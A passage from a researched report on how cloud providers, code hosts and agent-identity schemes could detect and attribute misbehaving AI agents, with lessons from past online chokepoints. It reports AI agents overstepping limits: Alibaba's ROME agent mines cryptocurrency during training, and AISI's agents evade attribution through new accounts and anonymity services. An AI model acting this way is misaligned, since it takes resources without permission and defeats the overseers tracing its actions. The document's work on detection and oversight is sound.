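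*Let It Flow* describes these actions as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, meaning that the model picked them up as a means to something else. The team matched independent records, which is good evidence that the agent's tool calls caused the traffic. The explanation of why it made them is much weaker. Mining doesn't obviously help a model pass a programming test, and ROME might have been repeating something from its training data, which drew on about a million GitHub repositories, or following text it came across during a task. *Let It Flow* also doesn't report when the incident happened, how long it lasted, how much the agent mined or who controlled the outside address.

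GPU load alone probably would not have revealed the mining. In the team's training system, demand for GPUs jumps each time the model is updated, then falls while a few slow attempts finish, leaving many GPUs underused. Extra work on them could easily look like training. The firewall provided a clearer signal because a training server rarely needs to contact a mining service.

In response, the team investigated the servers and changed the model's training. It sorted the unsafe behaviour into categories, built tasks with hidden temptations, such as a chance to edit protected system files, and added examples of an agent completing such tasks safely. The account of the incident gives no figures for how much this reduced the violations.

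### Why a customer's machine is harder to investigate

Alibaba's researchers could explain the alerts because they had the firewall and server records, the tasks and a log of what the model did at each step. They could also stop a training run without breaking a contract or cutting off someone's business.

If an outside customer had been training ROME, Alibaba Cloud might have had only the firewall alerts and its own measurements. That evidence would also have fitted a hijacked server or a customer mining on purpose. Alibaba's own team had far better access and still guessed wrong at first. The provider could have sent the customer the times and addresses and asked for an explanation, which would probably have led an honest customer to check its logs. But a dishonest customer could have blamed an intruder.

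Alerts about traffic or credentials also revealed the AISI and OpenAI incidents internally, and staff then used the agents' own records to explain the alerts. A cloud provider can supply such alerts to any customer, but it usually needs the customer's help to explain them.

A better identity check would not have helped at Alibaba either, because the company knew who was using the servers. The main proposals for making cloud providers responsible for AI oversight still begin with the customer's identity.

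### Proposals for checking customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones, a practice called "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed something similar for companies that rent out the computing power, or "compute", for training AI models. Providers would check and keep records on customers whose use passed a threshold, and report high-risk ones. The threshold, which the government would adjust as technology changed, is meant to cover the developers of the most advanced models while exempting nearly everyone else.

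*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) sets out a wider role for providers. They would protect the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers were doing and enforce the rules. To verify a customer's activity, the provider would check the customer's identity, classify the workload (for example, as training a model or running a finished one) and add up the computation used. Much of this relies on measurements that providers already make for billing and maintenance.

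In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who wanted only one small machine. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), followed an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021.

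According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the proposal also covered proxy services, domain name services and the networks that deliver web content. Providers would have needed government approval for their identification programmes and would have faced audits. Security Info Watch's *Blank Rome's Anthony Rapa on New Proposed Rule* (2024) lists penalties of up to $368,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and up to 20 years in prison for criminal violations.

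Microsoft objected to what it called "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). It wanted the department to ask only for the data most likely to be useful. Microsoft had an obvious interest in a lighter rule because it would have had to pay for the checks. But the objection has some merit, because a provider that collects a name and address from every foreign customer learns nothing about what their machines are doing.

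As far as the public record shows, the Department of Commerce has neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the proposal, so it isn't binding. The AGORA database of AI laws listed it as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the part on AI training, but the identity checks came under a separate 2021 order.

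### The rule that took effect in November 2026

US export controls on AI chips now give some data centres a binding reason to check their customers. The latest rule is meant to stop companies from getting round those controls by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Since 2009 the bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it couldn't buy.

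The new rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) requires a licence for some sales of advanced chips. A seller needs one if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

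The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that were already providing this much compute to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The rule directs data centres to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including who owns or controls them (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This is close to a know-your-customer duty for the largest customers, but it isn't designed to find out whether they misuse agents.

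Congress has considered going further. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026)). The act would give the bureau explicit power to license remote access to controlled technology and punish violations. It was still a bill on 25 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). A day later, two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). This second bill is closer to abuse response, but providers could report only the misuse they had noticed.

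### Small machines and large thresholds

Most agents use far too little computing to reach a threshold designed for training. The 2023 executive order set its initial threshold for a large model at 10²⁶ operations. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed would take about 8,000 years to reach that. An operator who ran an open-weight model on eight such chips for a month would use about 1/12,000 of it. Most operators don't need those chips, because their agents call a model on the supplier's machines and can themselves run on a virtual machine without a GPU.

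Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. The government would have to lower it to almost nothing to cover the password-guessing agent on its $10 machine, and then every student with a test website would need an identity check. The 2024 proposal would have required checks even for small foreign customers, but not for an American operator running the same agent on the same machine.

Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme won't address every AI risk and present it as an addition to other measures. Its supporters can also argue that overseeing training lets the government act earlier. If the government knows who is developing the most capable models, it has a chance to demand safeguards before anyone builds an agent on them. This is a reasonable defence of the scheme as a way to oversee developers, but the scheme offers little help with an agent that uses a model already released to the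 public.

Identity checks without a threshold are more likely to help with small machines. They give investigators a name after an attack and, like GitLab's card check, make it harder for the same person to return under a new account. They help less if the attacker uses a stolen identity or breaks into a verified customer's account.

Large customers can avoid a threshold too, by dividing their work among data centres. A company that rented 300 H100s from each of four unconnected data centres would have 1,200 chips but stay well below 12 million units at each site. The November rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centres together. If the data centres belong to different companies, someone would have to combine their records, and a regulator is better placed to do that than any one provider.

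### Privacy and encryption

Providers could learn more by looking inside customers' machines, but customers have good reason to object because those machines hold medical records, trade secrets and private messages. Under European data protection law, a provider that stores personal data for a customer generally has to handle it on the customer's instructions. The Digital Services Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosting services to monitor what they store, but it leaves providers free to investigate on their own initiative, within the limits of other laws and their contracts.

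Encryption also limits what a provider can see, both in network traffic and in a machine's memory. The hypervisor can in principle read a virtual machine's memory, and Google sells a security service that uses this access to look for cryptocurrency-mining software. But customers can rent "confidential" machines, which encrypt their memory to keep the provider out, and Google's scan doesn't work on those. An attacker might hide an agent on the same kind of machine that a hospital would choose to protect patient data.

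Proponents reply that providers don't need to read anything to oversee large-scale training. The compute accounting in *Governing Through the Cloud* needs little more than the number and type of chips and the hours they ran. Workload classification can recognize a big training run because it keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they constantly exchange data. This reply is convincing for training because the activity is large and regular. An agent that reads a few web pages, calls a model and tries a password leaves no comparable pattern, and the provider may have to know what the agent sent to tell whether it did any harm.

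### Customers behind other customers

Many people rent machines from resellers, which buy capacity from a large provider and divide it among their own customers. The provider may have the reseller's name and payment details but nothing about the person running an agent. If the provider closes the reseller's account, the reseller's other customers lose their machines too.

The 2024 proposal tried to deal with this by making US providers pass the identity and reporting duties on to their foreign resellers, as Security Info Watch reported. The November 2026 rule regulates the chips instead. According to Morrison Foerster, it still applies if a data centre changes how it uses them after the sale, and it covers companies outside the original deal. Both depend on the reseller to ask the right questions and answer truthfully. A small reseller that competes on price has little reason to turn customers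 away unless it expects someone to check.

A provider can still isolate a virtual machine without knowing who rented it, but it needs the reseller's help to keep that person from renting another one.

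## Would verified identities for agents help?

A code host or cloud provider can often stop an agent without knowing whose it is. Agents can name themselves in a commit message or web request, but an impostor can use the same name. On 18 May 2026 an attacker pushed 5,718 commits to 5,561 GitHub repositories in just over six hours, under names such as "build-bot" and "ci-bot" and with messages that looked like routine CI maintenance. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker forged the names and used stolen tokens and keys to push the commits. Several groups have proposed identities that a platform could verify.

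### What each design would prove

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about that instance available to anyone who deals with it. The paper compares this to aircraft identification. Each Boeing 747 has its own identifier that people can use to look up information about that plane and others of its type. If the agent fixing the date-handling library had an ID, a maintainer could see that the same session had sent the same fix to forty other projects. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most worthwhile where an agent makes payments or contacts real people, and sending a stranger a pull request arguably counts as contact.

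*AICID* (2026), a prototype identity system for scientific publishing, gives each AI contributor a permanent number and a public profile. The profile lists the contributor's name and type, its model and version, its human operator and the work it has contributed to. The profile's reliability depends on how well these details are checked. If nobody verifies the operator's name, for example, an attacker can register under someone else's.

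In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues treat IDs as one part of a larger system outside the agents, much as HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections, sits outside any one website. This system would link actions to agents and their users, shape how agents deal with one another, and help people detect and repair harm. HTTPS confirms which domain a visitor has reached, but phishing sites use it too, which suggests that a verified ID would not show that an agent is trustworthy.

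*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) focuses on permission. An operator would sign a digital authorisation stating, for example, that an agent may push changes to one repository until Friday. The agent would present it with each request, and the code host would verify that the requester was an agent, that a particular person had sent it, and that this person had allowed the action. The host would reject a push to any other repository. South and colleagues argue that this could work much like the way people already let an app read their calendar.

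Personhood credentials address the separate problem of one operator posing as many people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer, such as a government, give each person a single credential. Cryptography would let the holder prove to a website that they have one without revealing who they are, and the holder would appear under a different pseudonym on each site. A site could then limit each person to one account.

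| Design | What a platform could verify | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Which agent it is dealing with, and what the registry lists about it | Whether the listed information is true, unless someone has checked |
| Signed delegation | That a particular person allowed this agent to take this action | Whether that person means harm |
| Personhood credential | That a real person obtained the credential | Who the person is, and whether an agent is now using the account |
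| Web Bot Auth | That the holder of a key published at a certain web address signed the request | Who gave the agent its instructions |

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is the furthest along of these designs. Websites mostly recognise bots by their network addresses or by the User-Agent, a line of text a program sends to identify itself. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) point out that anyone can copy a User-Agent and that a cloud address reveals little about the customer renting it. They work for Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, and for Google.

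Their protocol uses a pair of keys. The private key creates signatures, and the public key can only check them. Suppose the agent working on the date-handling library runs on its supplier's servers and needs a page from a documentation site.

1. The supplier keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a file at a standard address on its own domain.
2. The agent signs parts of its request with the private key. It has to sign at least the name of the site and the address of the key file. It also includes the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint that identifies the key.
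3. The site reads the address, fetches the file and finds the key with that fingerprint. It keeps a copy of the file so that it doesn't have to fetch it for every request.
4. The site checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the signed parts or the signature has expired. If the site can't reach the key file, it has no answer, and Meunier and Major advise against counting that as a pass or a failure.
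5. The site applies its own policy. It might allow the supplier's agents ten pages a minute, show them a simpler version of the page, or turn them away.

A valid signature shows that someone holding the supplier's key signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, as Meunier and Major point out, or whether the agent is harmless. An operator who wants to start over can publish a new key at a new address.

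The signature may also cover only part of the request. If the agent signs only the minimum, anyone who captures the request can reuse the signature until it expires, either to ask the same site for another page or to send it different content. Agents can prevent this by signing more of the request. Meunier and Major recommend a signature lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal blog. A stolen key is harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to revoke it. The supplier can delete the key from its file, but each site will accept the key until the site's stored copy of the file expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example.

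A code host would learn less from Web Bot Auth than an ordinary website does. A request to GitHub's API usually carries a token that identifies an account, so a signature would add only the name of the agent's supplier. It would add nothing for many agents that run on developers' laptops, because a supplier can't safely put its private key on machines where any user could extract it. The protocol also covers only web requests, so it would miss the commits that many developers upload over SSH.

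The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has not yet approved the protocol. Its working group took over the draft around the start of September 2026 and intends it to become a standard. *web-bot-auth* lists 30 April as the target for submitting the specification for approval, so the group is behind schedule.

Companies are using the protocol anyway. Cloudflare's firewall and bot-management products check the signatures, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests. According to AgentLair's *Web Bot Auth*, Google has built the protocol into its Cloud Fraud Defense service, though AgentLair sells identity services for agents and has an interest in making the protocol look established. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), describes a card on which an agent's supplier states its identity,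 purpose and expected request rate. A site could then notice if an agent listed at one request a second was sending fifty.

### Letting agents open accounts

Some companies now want agents as customers. In spring 2026 Cloudflare, which also sells hosting, began letting agents open accounts through Stripe, a payments company. The person behind the agent signs in to Stripe and accepts Cloudflare's terms. Stripe then vouches for the person and handles payment without showing the agent a card number. The agent receives an access token that lets it put a website online. The agent with the date-handling library could publish its demonstration this way without its operator filling in a Cloudflare form.

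An account that an agent opens through Stripe is linked to a payment method and a person who has accepted the terms. GitHub has the seemingly stricter rule that a human must create every account, but a free account may be linked only to an email address. For misuse that depends on thousands of cheap accounts, the link to a payment method matters more than whether a human created each account.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with agents inside companies. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents, and asked how an organisation should identify its agents, limit their permissions and keep records that link each action to a person. These standards could help a company whose own agent exceeds its instructions. A maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger's agent would benefit only if code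 hosts and agent suppliers adopted them too.

### Amazon's case against undisclosed agents

The main legal test of whether agents must identify themselves is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has a built-in agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered password-protected accounts without disclosing that it was an agent. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

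In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop, on the grounds that the Assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

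The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Perplexity on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges closely examined how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the customer's computer contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the agent was "a tool, not a person", and that the customer had accessed Amazon's site.

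The decision is narrower than that phrase suggests, because it concerned a preliminary order and the judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win. They noted that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose supplier contacted the site directly. They also left Amazon free to sue over breach of its terms of service. The court let its ruling stand on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

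Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the amended complaint Amazon filed on 21 September, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on how the Assistant reaches Amazon, so the accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns that point. The latest reports describe no further developments in the case.

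Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. It complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon blocked Muse without its cooperation, which suggests that a large site can recognise a popular agent that doesn't identify itself. A home-made agent with a handful of users would probably be much harder to recognise.

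The August ruling fits GitHub's approach of holding the account's owner responsible. If an operator misuses their own account, GitHub can close it without relying on hacking law. Hacking law is more useful when someone uses another person's token, because the person using it has no permission from anyone.

Amazon's dispute with Meta also shows why a harmless agent might not identify itself. If Muse had identified itself, Amazon could have blocked it with a single rule. Suppliers will hesitate to sign their agents' requests if sites mainly use the signatures to block agents.

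### Will only the honest ones identify themselves?

An attacker has no reason to carry a truthful ID, and Meunier and Major write that their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". Supporters of agent identity answer that platforms can give unidentified traffic fewer rights and hold the operators of identified agents to account.

A platform can give unsigned senders fewer rights by restricting only the riskier actions. Anyone could still read public code and fix a bug in one project, but an account would have to identify someone responsible for it before sending changes to dozens of strangers. Blocking everything unsigned wouldn't work, because most web requests carry no signature, whether they come from a person, a script or an agent. Meunier and Major therefore stress that a missing signature reveals nothing about the sender.

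If GitHub had let each unidentified account send pull requests to only one new project a day, Kai Gritun would have reached 14 repositories in two weeks instead of 95. Its operator would have needed seven accounts to reach all 95. Opening six more would be a minor nuisance if each required only an email address, but if each required a personhood credential, the operator would have to find six other people willing to lend theirs.

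Some people would lend or sell their credentials, as some already sell their social media accounts. Even a price of 50 cents per account would have made the PURPLEURCHIN mining operation unprofitable, but an attacker who wants to plant malware in a popular library needs only one or two accounts and would pay far more for them. Limits on unidentified accounts therefore work much better against bulk misuse than against targeted attacks.

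Accountability works best when the operator meant no harm. If MJ Rathbun had carried a verified operator's name, or just a working contact address, the matplotlib maintainers could have asked the operator to switch it off and take down the blog post. Fedora's developers had a name, but they couldn't be sure who was running the agent because the account might have been stolen.

An agent may also be able to drop its own ID. AISI's agents used new accounts and anonymity services to hide, so they would presumably have dropped an AISI label too. To prevent this, the operator has to attach the identity outside the agent's control, for example at a gateway that signs every request leaving the test machine and blocks any other route to the internet. If AISI had used such a gateway, GitHub could have contacted it on the first day.

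*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent afterwards instead of registering it in advance. Investigators place a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, where the agent will read it. A maintainer, for example, might hide one in a reply to a suspicious pull request. The supplier of the agent's model can then search its records for the canary and identify the customer responsible. In tests on real agents, a simple distinctive phrase identified nearly all those whose operators weren't trying to hide. For operators who filter or reword what their agents read, the canary is made part of the text's meaning, so that removing it makes the agent worse at its task.

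This spares ordinary users from identifying themselves all the time, but it works only if a supplier keeps records and is willing to search them. An operator running an open-weight model on their own machine has no such supplier. Suppliers would also need a rule about whose requests to honour, or anyone could use a canary to identify a critic who used an agent.

### When the account is real and the user is not

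The attacker behind the November 2026 campaign avoided having to establish an identity by using the stolen accounts of 4,837 real GitHub users. Starting on 10 November, the attacker opened pull requests titled "docs: dependency audit notes" from each account to find out which repositories the account could change. In some of those repositories, the attacker then used a script of about 1,500 lines to collect passwords and cloud keys from CI jobs.

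Researchers at SafeDep, a security company, found malicious commits in 8,093 repositories over about 40 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). In 7,309 of them, the attacker had added the secret-stealing script to an existing workflow. SafeDep searched only the main branches of public repositories, so the real total was higher. Most of the 61,764 repositories tested received only the test, so the fact that the script ran in about 3% of them understates how well the method worked.

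These accounts would have passed most identity checks because they belonged to real people, so a personhood credential presented at sign-up would have been genuine. Verification may have made such accounts more valuable to steal, if it gave them more rights.

Nobody has explained how the attacker obtained the credentials. Datadog Security Labs describes other campaigns in which attackers used tokens that their owners had posted by accident or that malware had stolen from their computers. GitHub could make such tokens less useful to attackers by accepting them only in requests signed with a private key that never leaves the owner's device. A thief who found a token in an old log could not use it without the key, though malware on the device could still use the key to sign requests.

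Narrower permissions would have helped more. Zorz reports that 10,431 of the test pull requests went to repositories that the account holder didn't own but could change as a collaborator or organisation member. One stolen token exposed every project its owner could write to. Under a scheme like South and colleagues', an authorisation for a single repository would have exposed only that repository. This limit holds even if the identity is stolen, as long as the thief can't issue new authorisations.

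The attacker also exploited one kind of verified identity. Cloud providers can let a CI workflow sign in by proving which repository it belongs to, so that the project doesn't have to store a password. The script added this kind of access to victims' Microsoft Azure applications for workflows in the compromised repository. On Amazon's cloud, it rewrote one of the victim's access rules to accept any Amazon customer. Both changes would have left the attacker a way back in after the owner replaced every password and token.

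Knowing who owned the accounts did help with the clean-up. Any account that opened one of the test pull requests was compromised, so investigators knew whom to warn. The attacker tried to remove other evidence, usually by undoing the change within minutes and deleting the logs. Often the only remaining sign that the script had run was a missing number in the repository's list of CI jobs.

### The cost to pseudonymous developers

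Many developers contribute under a username that can't be traced to them. Some live under governments that punish people for writing privacy software, some have had to escape harassment, and some don't want their employer to read their hobby projects. Requiring every account holder or agent operator to provide a legal name would drive some of them away. It would also create a collection of names that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

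The designs differ a good deal in how well they protect anonymity. AICID puts the human operator on a public page, which suits scientists, who want credit, but not dissidents. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual and suggest naming a role or a company instead. Adler and colleagues' credentials protect pseudonyms best, since a site learns only that some person is behind the account. But people would still need an issuer they trust, and those without identity documents could be shut out, as people without bank cards were when GitLab began checking cards.

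Limiting each person to one credential could also make mistaken bans permanent. At present, someone whom GitHub suspends by mistake can open a new account and carry on, but GitHub could block the new account if it recognised the person's credential. With error rates like those of the detectors tested so far, a platform would need a much better appeals process before it tied bans to credentials.

Independent developers who build their own agents might lose out too. Publishing a key for Web Bot Auth costs little more than a domain name, but site operators may admit only the suppliers they have heard of. They would then treat a hobbyist's well-behaved agent like an unidentified one, even though its signature is valid.

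A platform can avoid much of this harm by asking for identity only when an action puts other people at risk, and by accepting a deposit, a personhood credential or another member's recommendation in place of a name. A pseudonymous developer could then keep fixing bugs in a few projects as before, but would have to provide a name or one of these substitutes to run an agent across a hundred projects.

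## Where have online chokepoints worked, and do developer platforms meet the same conditions?

Closing an account, even one with a verified owner, achieves little if the operator can carry on elsewhere. A chokepoint is an intermediary that can stop an activity because the activity has to pass through it. Police, journalists and researchers have looked for chokepoints in spam, criminal hosting and the market for attacks on websites. Their results since 2008 give a fair idea of when chokepoints work.

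### Who took the money for spam

Spam makes money only if someone buys what it advertises. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced spam from the email to the sale. Between August and October 2010, they collected almost a billion web addresses from seven outside feeds and from spam-sending programs they ran themselves. They visited the sites, grouped them by the sales organisation behind them, and recorded who supplied the domain names and servers. They then placed more than 100 orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software to find out which banks took the money.

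The researchers got bank details for 76 purchases, which had gone through 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam advertising them. Domain registration was fairly concentrated too, since one Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a seller could get a new domain for less than a dollar and a new server for as little as $30 a month, while replacing a bank took at least several days and often weeks.

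Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American banks refuse card payments to banks on a blacklist. Investigators could make a few test purchases and update the list faster than the sellers could open new accounts.

Nobody cut off the banks during the study, so the researchers identified a promising chokepoint but didn't test it. They kept ordering for four more months and found only one new bank, which suggests that few banks would take this business. But three pharmacy programmes, including two of the largest, moved to that new bank around the same day in January, so programmes could still switch banks.

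### Four months without McColo

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose. Criminals used its servers to control botnets, networks of hijacked computers believed to send more than 75% of the world's spam. Brian Krebs, a security blogger for the Washington Post, spent several months gathering evidence and then contacted McColo's two main internet providers. They disconnected the company on 11 November 2008, and spam fell almost immediately, according to Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008).

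Estimates of the fall in spam after McColo's shutdown ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, measured about 60%. It thought the low estimates probably came from people who counted spam after a blocklist had already removed much of it. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reported that Richard Clayton of Cambridge University had studied one internet provider's mail and found that some customers benefited much less than others. Some spam filters also worked less well after the shutdown.

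Spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to return to its old level, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Google dated the full recovery to the second half of March, while the security company MessageLabs dated it to February. eWeek reported that Google's security team thought spammers were adopting new methods to survive another such shutdown.

The hijacked computers had stayed infected throughout, and when another provider, Telia, reconnected McColo for a few hours, Spamhaus saw them start sending spam again. The criminals needed new control servers, but they still had their botnets. An operator whose account GitHub closes is in a similar position, because the agent, its instructions and its model remain.

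### Closing services that sell attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured what happened when police acted against booters. The study used five years of records from decoy machines that attackers had used by mistake, and the running totals of attacks that booters published on their websites. A statistical model estimated how many attacks to expect each week, given the season and the long-term trend.

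Five drops below the expected level were statistically significant:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI arrests and seizures, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

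Broad action seems to have worked better than closing one service. When Webstresser, the largest booter of its day, was closed, customers found others within weeks. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 domain names, taking seven services offline, including two of the three largest. The other large one then held about 60% of the remaining market. Growth resumed the following March, when one of the closed services returned under a similar name. Many customers had found and compared booters on HackForums, so closing its market affected many services without touching their servers.

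The causes of the drops are less certain than the drops themselves. Collier and colleagues looked for drops in the data and then matched them to events, and they had no comparable case without police action. They don't attribute all of the 40% drop after the Mirai sentencing to the sentencing, because other disruptions happened around the same time and court cases had no consistent effect. Some booters also switched to types of attack that the decoys couldn't record. The booters' own attack totals kept growing after March 2019, while the decoys' figures levelled off.

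PayPal tested payments as a chokepoint by closing accounts linked to booters. Only 11% of vDOS's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. That must have reduced vDOS's revenue, but it probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

Warning adverts may have worked as well as the arrests. For about six months from December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British addresses stopped growing, while attacks on American ones kept rising. The adverts probably put off newcomers rather than committed attackers. A code host could try similar warnings with operators who haven't noticed that their agents are pestering maintainers.

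### A criminal host with 394 suppliers

Some hosting companies promise to ignore complaints. MaxiDed was one of them until police seized its servers in May 2018, and its database shows why such a business is hard to cut off. MaxiDed owned little of what it sold, relying mostly on 14 merchants who rented machines from ordinary hosting companies, which it then resold under its own name.

The machines came from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of them supplied half the servers sold with permission for abuse, but they weren't a chokepoint because the merchants had hundreds of alternatives. Only about a fifth of the abuse-friendly packages on offer ever sold, so demand, rather than the supply of servers, limited MaxiDed's sales. The suppliers often couldn't have known who was using their machines. In a sample of addresses from 22 reputable companies, the public registration records listed a reseller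 for only 24%, and none listed MaxiDed.

Customers bore the remaining risk. They paid in advance, and those with the riskiest plans typically rented for a month at a time. About 19% of the servers on those plans went offline early, and the median loss was six days. When one customer's server went down after complaints, MaxiDed offered to switch it back on for a $300 "abuse fee".

Cutting off payments would have been more likely to stop MaxiDed in its early years, when most of its money came through one service, WebMoney. But it tried 23 payment methods over time, and added eight cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017 as PayPal became harder to use. Its low profit may have been its weakest point. It made about $280,000 over seven years, before wages and office costs, so even a modest rise in costs could have put it out of business.

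### Five conditions

These cases suggest five conditions for a lasting chokepoint:

1. Concentration: few intermediaries can supply what the activity needs. Three banks met this condition, and 394 hosting companies didn't.
2. Visibility: the intermediary can recognise the activity, or someone else can show it the evidence. Test purchases exposed the banks, while MaxiDed's suppliers saw only a merchant renting a server.
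3. Costly replacement: finding another intermediary takes time or money. NauNet's large share of spam domains mattered little because a domain cost so little.
4. Incentive: the intermediary does better by acting than by looking away. Visa's fines for mislabelling risky sales probably explain why most spam shops' banks labelled them correctly.
5. Authority: the intermediary has the legal and technical power to act. McColo's providers could disconnect it, whereas it wasn't clear that the spammers' sales were illegal in the countries where their banks were.

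McColo's disconnection met every condition except costly replacement, which is probably why it worked so quickly and wore off within months.

### How developer platforms compare

Concentration depends on whether the agent needs a particular target or just any machine. An attacker who wants to change the date-handling library on GitHub has to go through GitHub, but an agent that needs computing time can go almost anywhere. Miners spread across many CI services, and MaxiDed's suppliers show how many companies rent out servers. GitHub is therefore a better chokepoint for attacks on its projects than for the theft of compute. A cloud provider is a weak chokepoint for either unless the victim is its customer.

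Code hosts can also best detect harmful content, since they can read a proposed change and run it in isolation. CI services and cloud providers find it harder to tell what a job or machine is for. All three can act on a good report from outside, as McColo's providers did.

Developer platforms fall furthest short of the banks in how hard it is to replace a lost account. Levchenko and colleagues' blacklist depended on investigators working faster than sellers could open new bank accounts. On GitHub, the attacker has the advantage because software can open several free accounts in a minute, while an investigation may take days.

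Twitter's experience shows how quickly account sellers adapt. Researchers bought 120,000 fake Twitter accounts for about $5,000 (roughly 4 cents each) and used them to train a detector. After Twitter acted on the detector's results, 90% of the accounts the researchers then bought had already been suspended, so at an unchanged price, a working account would have cost about 40 cents. Two weeks later, half of the newly bought accounts worked, lowering that cost to about 8 cents.

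An account with a good history is harder to replace, but sometimes only slightly. Kai Gritun had contributions accepted within two weeks, and the attackers in November used thousands of stolen accounts that already had write access. A payment-card check makes accounts harder to replace on cloud services for the same reason it does on CI services.

Platforms have plenty of authority under their own terms, and the European duty to give reasons rarely prevents them from stopping malware. But they can't reach an agent on the operator's own computer or switch off its model.

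### The case for treating them as chokepoints

Supporters of platform action can point out that an attacker eventually has to touch something the victim uses. If GitHub blocks a malicious change to a project, it does not matter where the agent planned the attack. GitHub also holds the access tokens, the accounts' history and the logs that connect one attempt with the next. An agent running on a private machine still leaves this evidence when it acts on GitHub.

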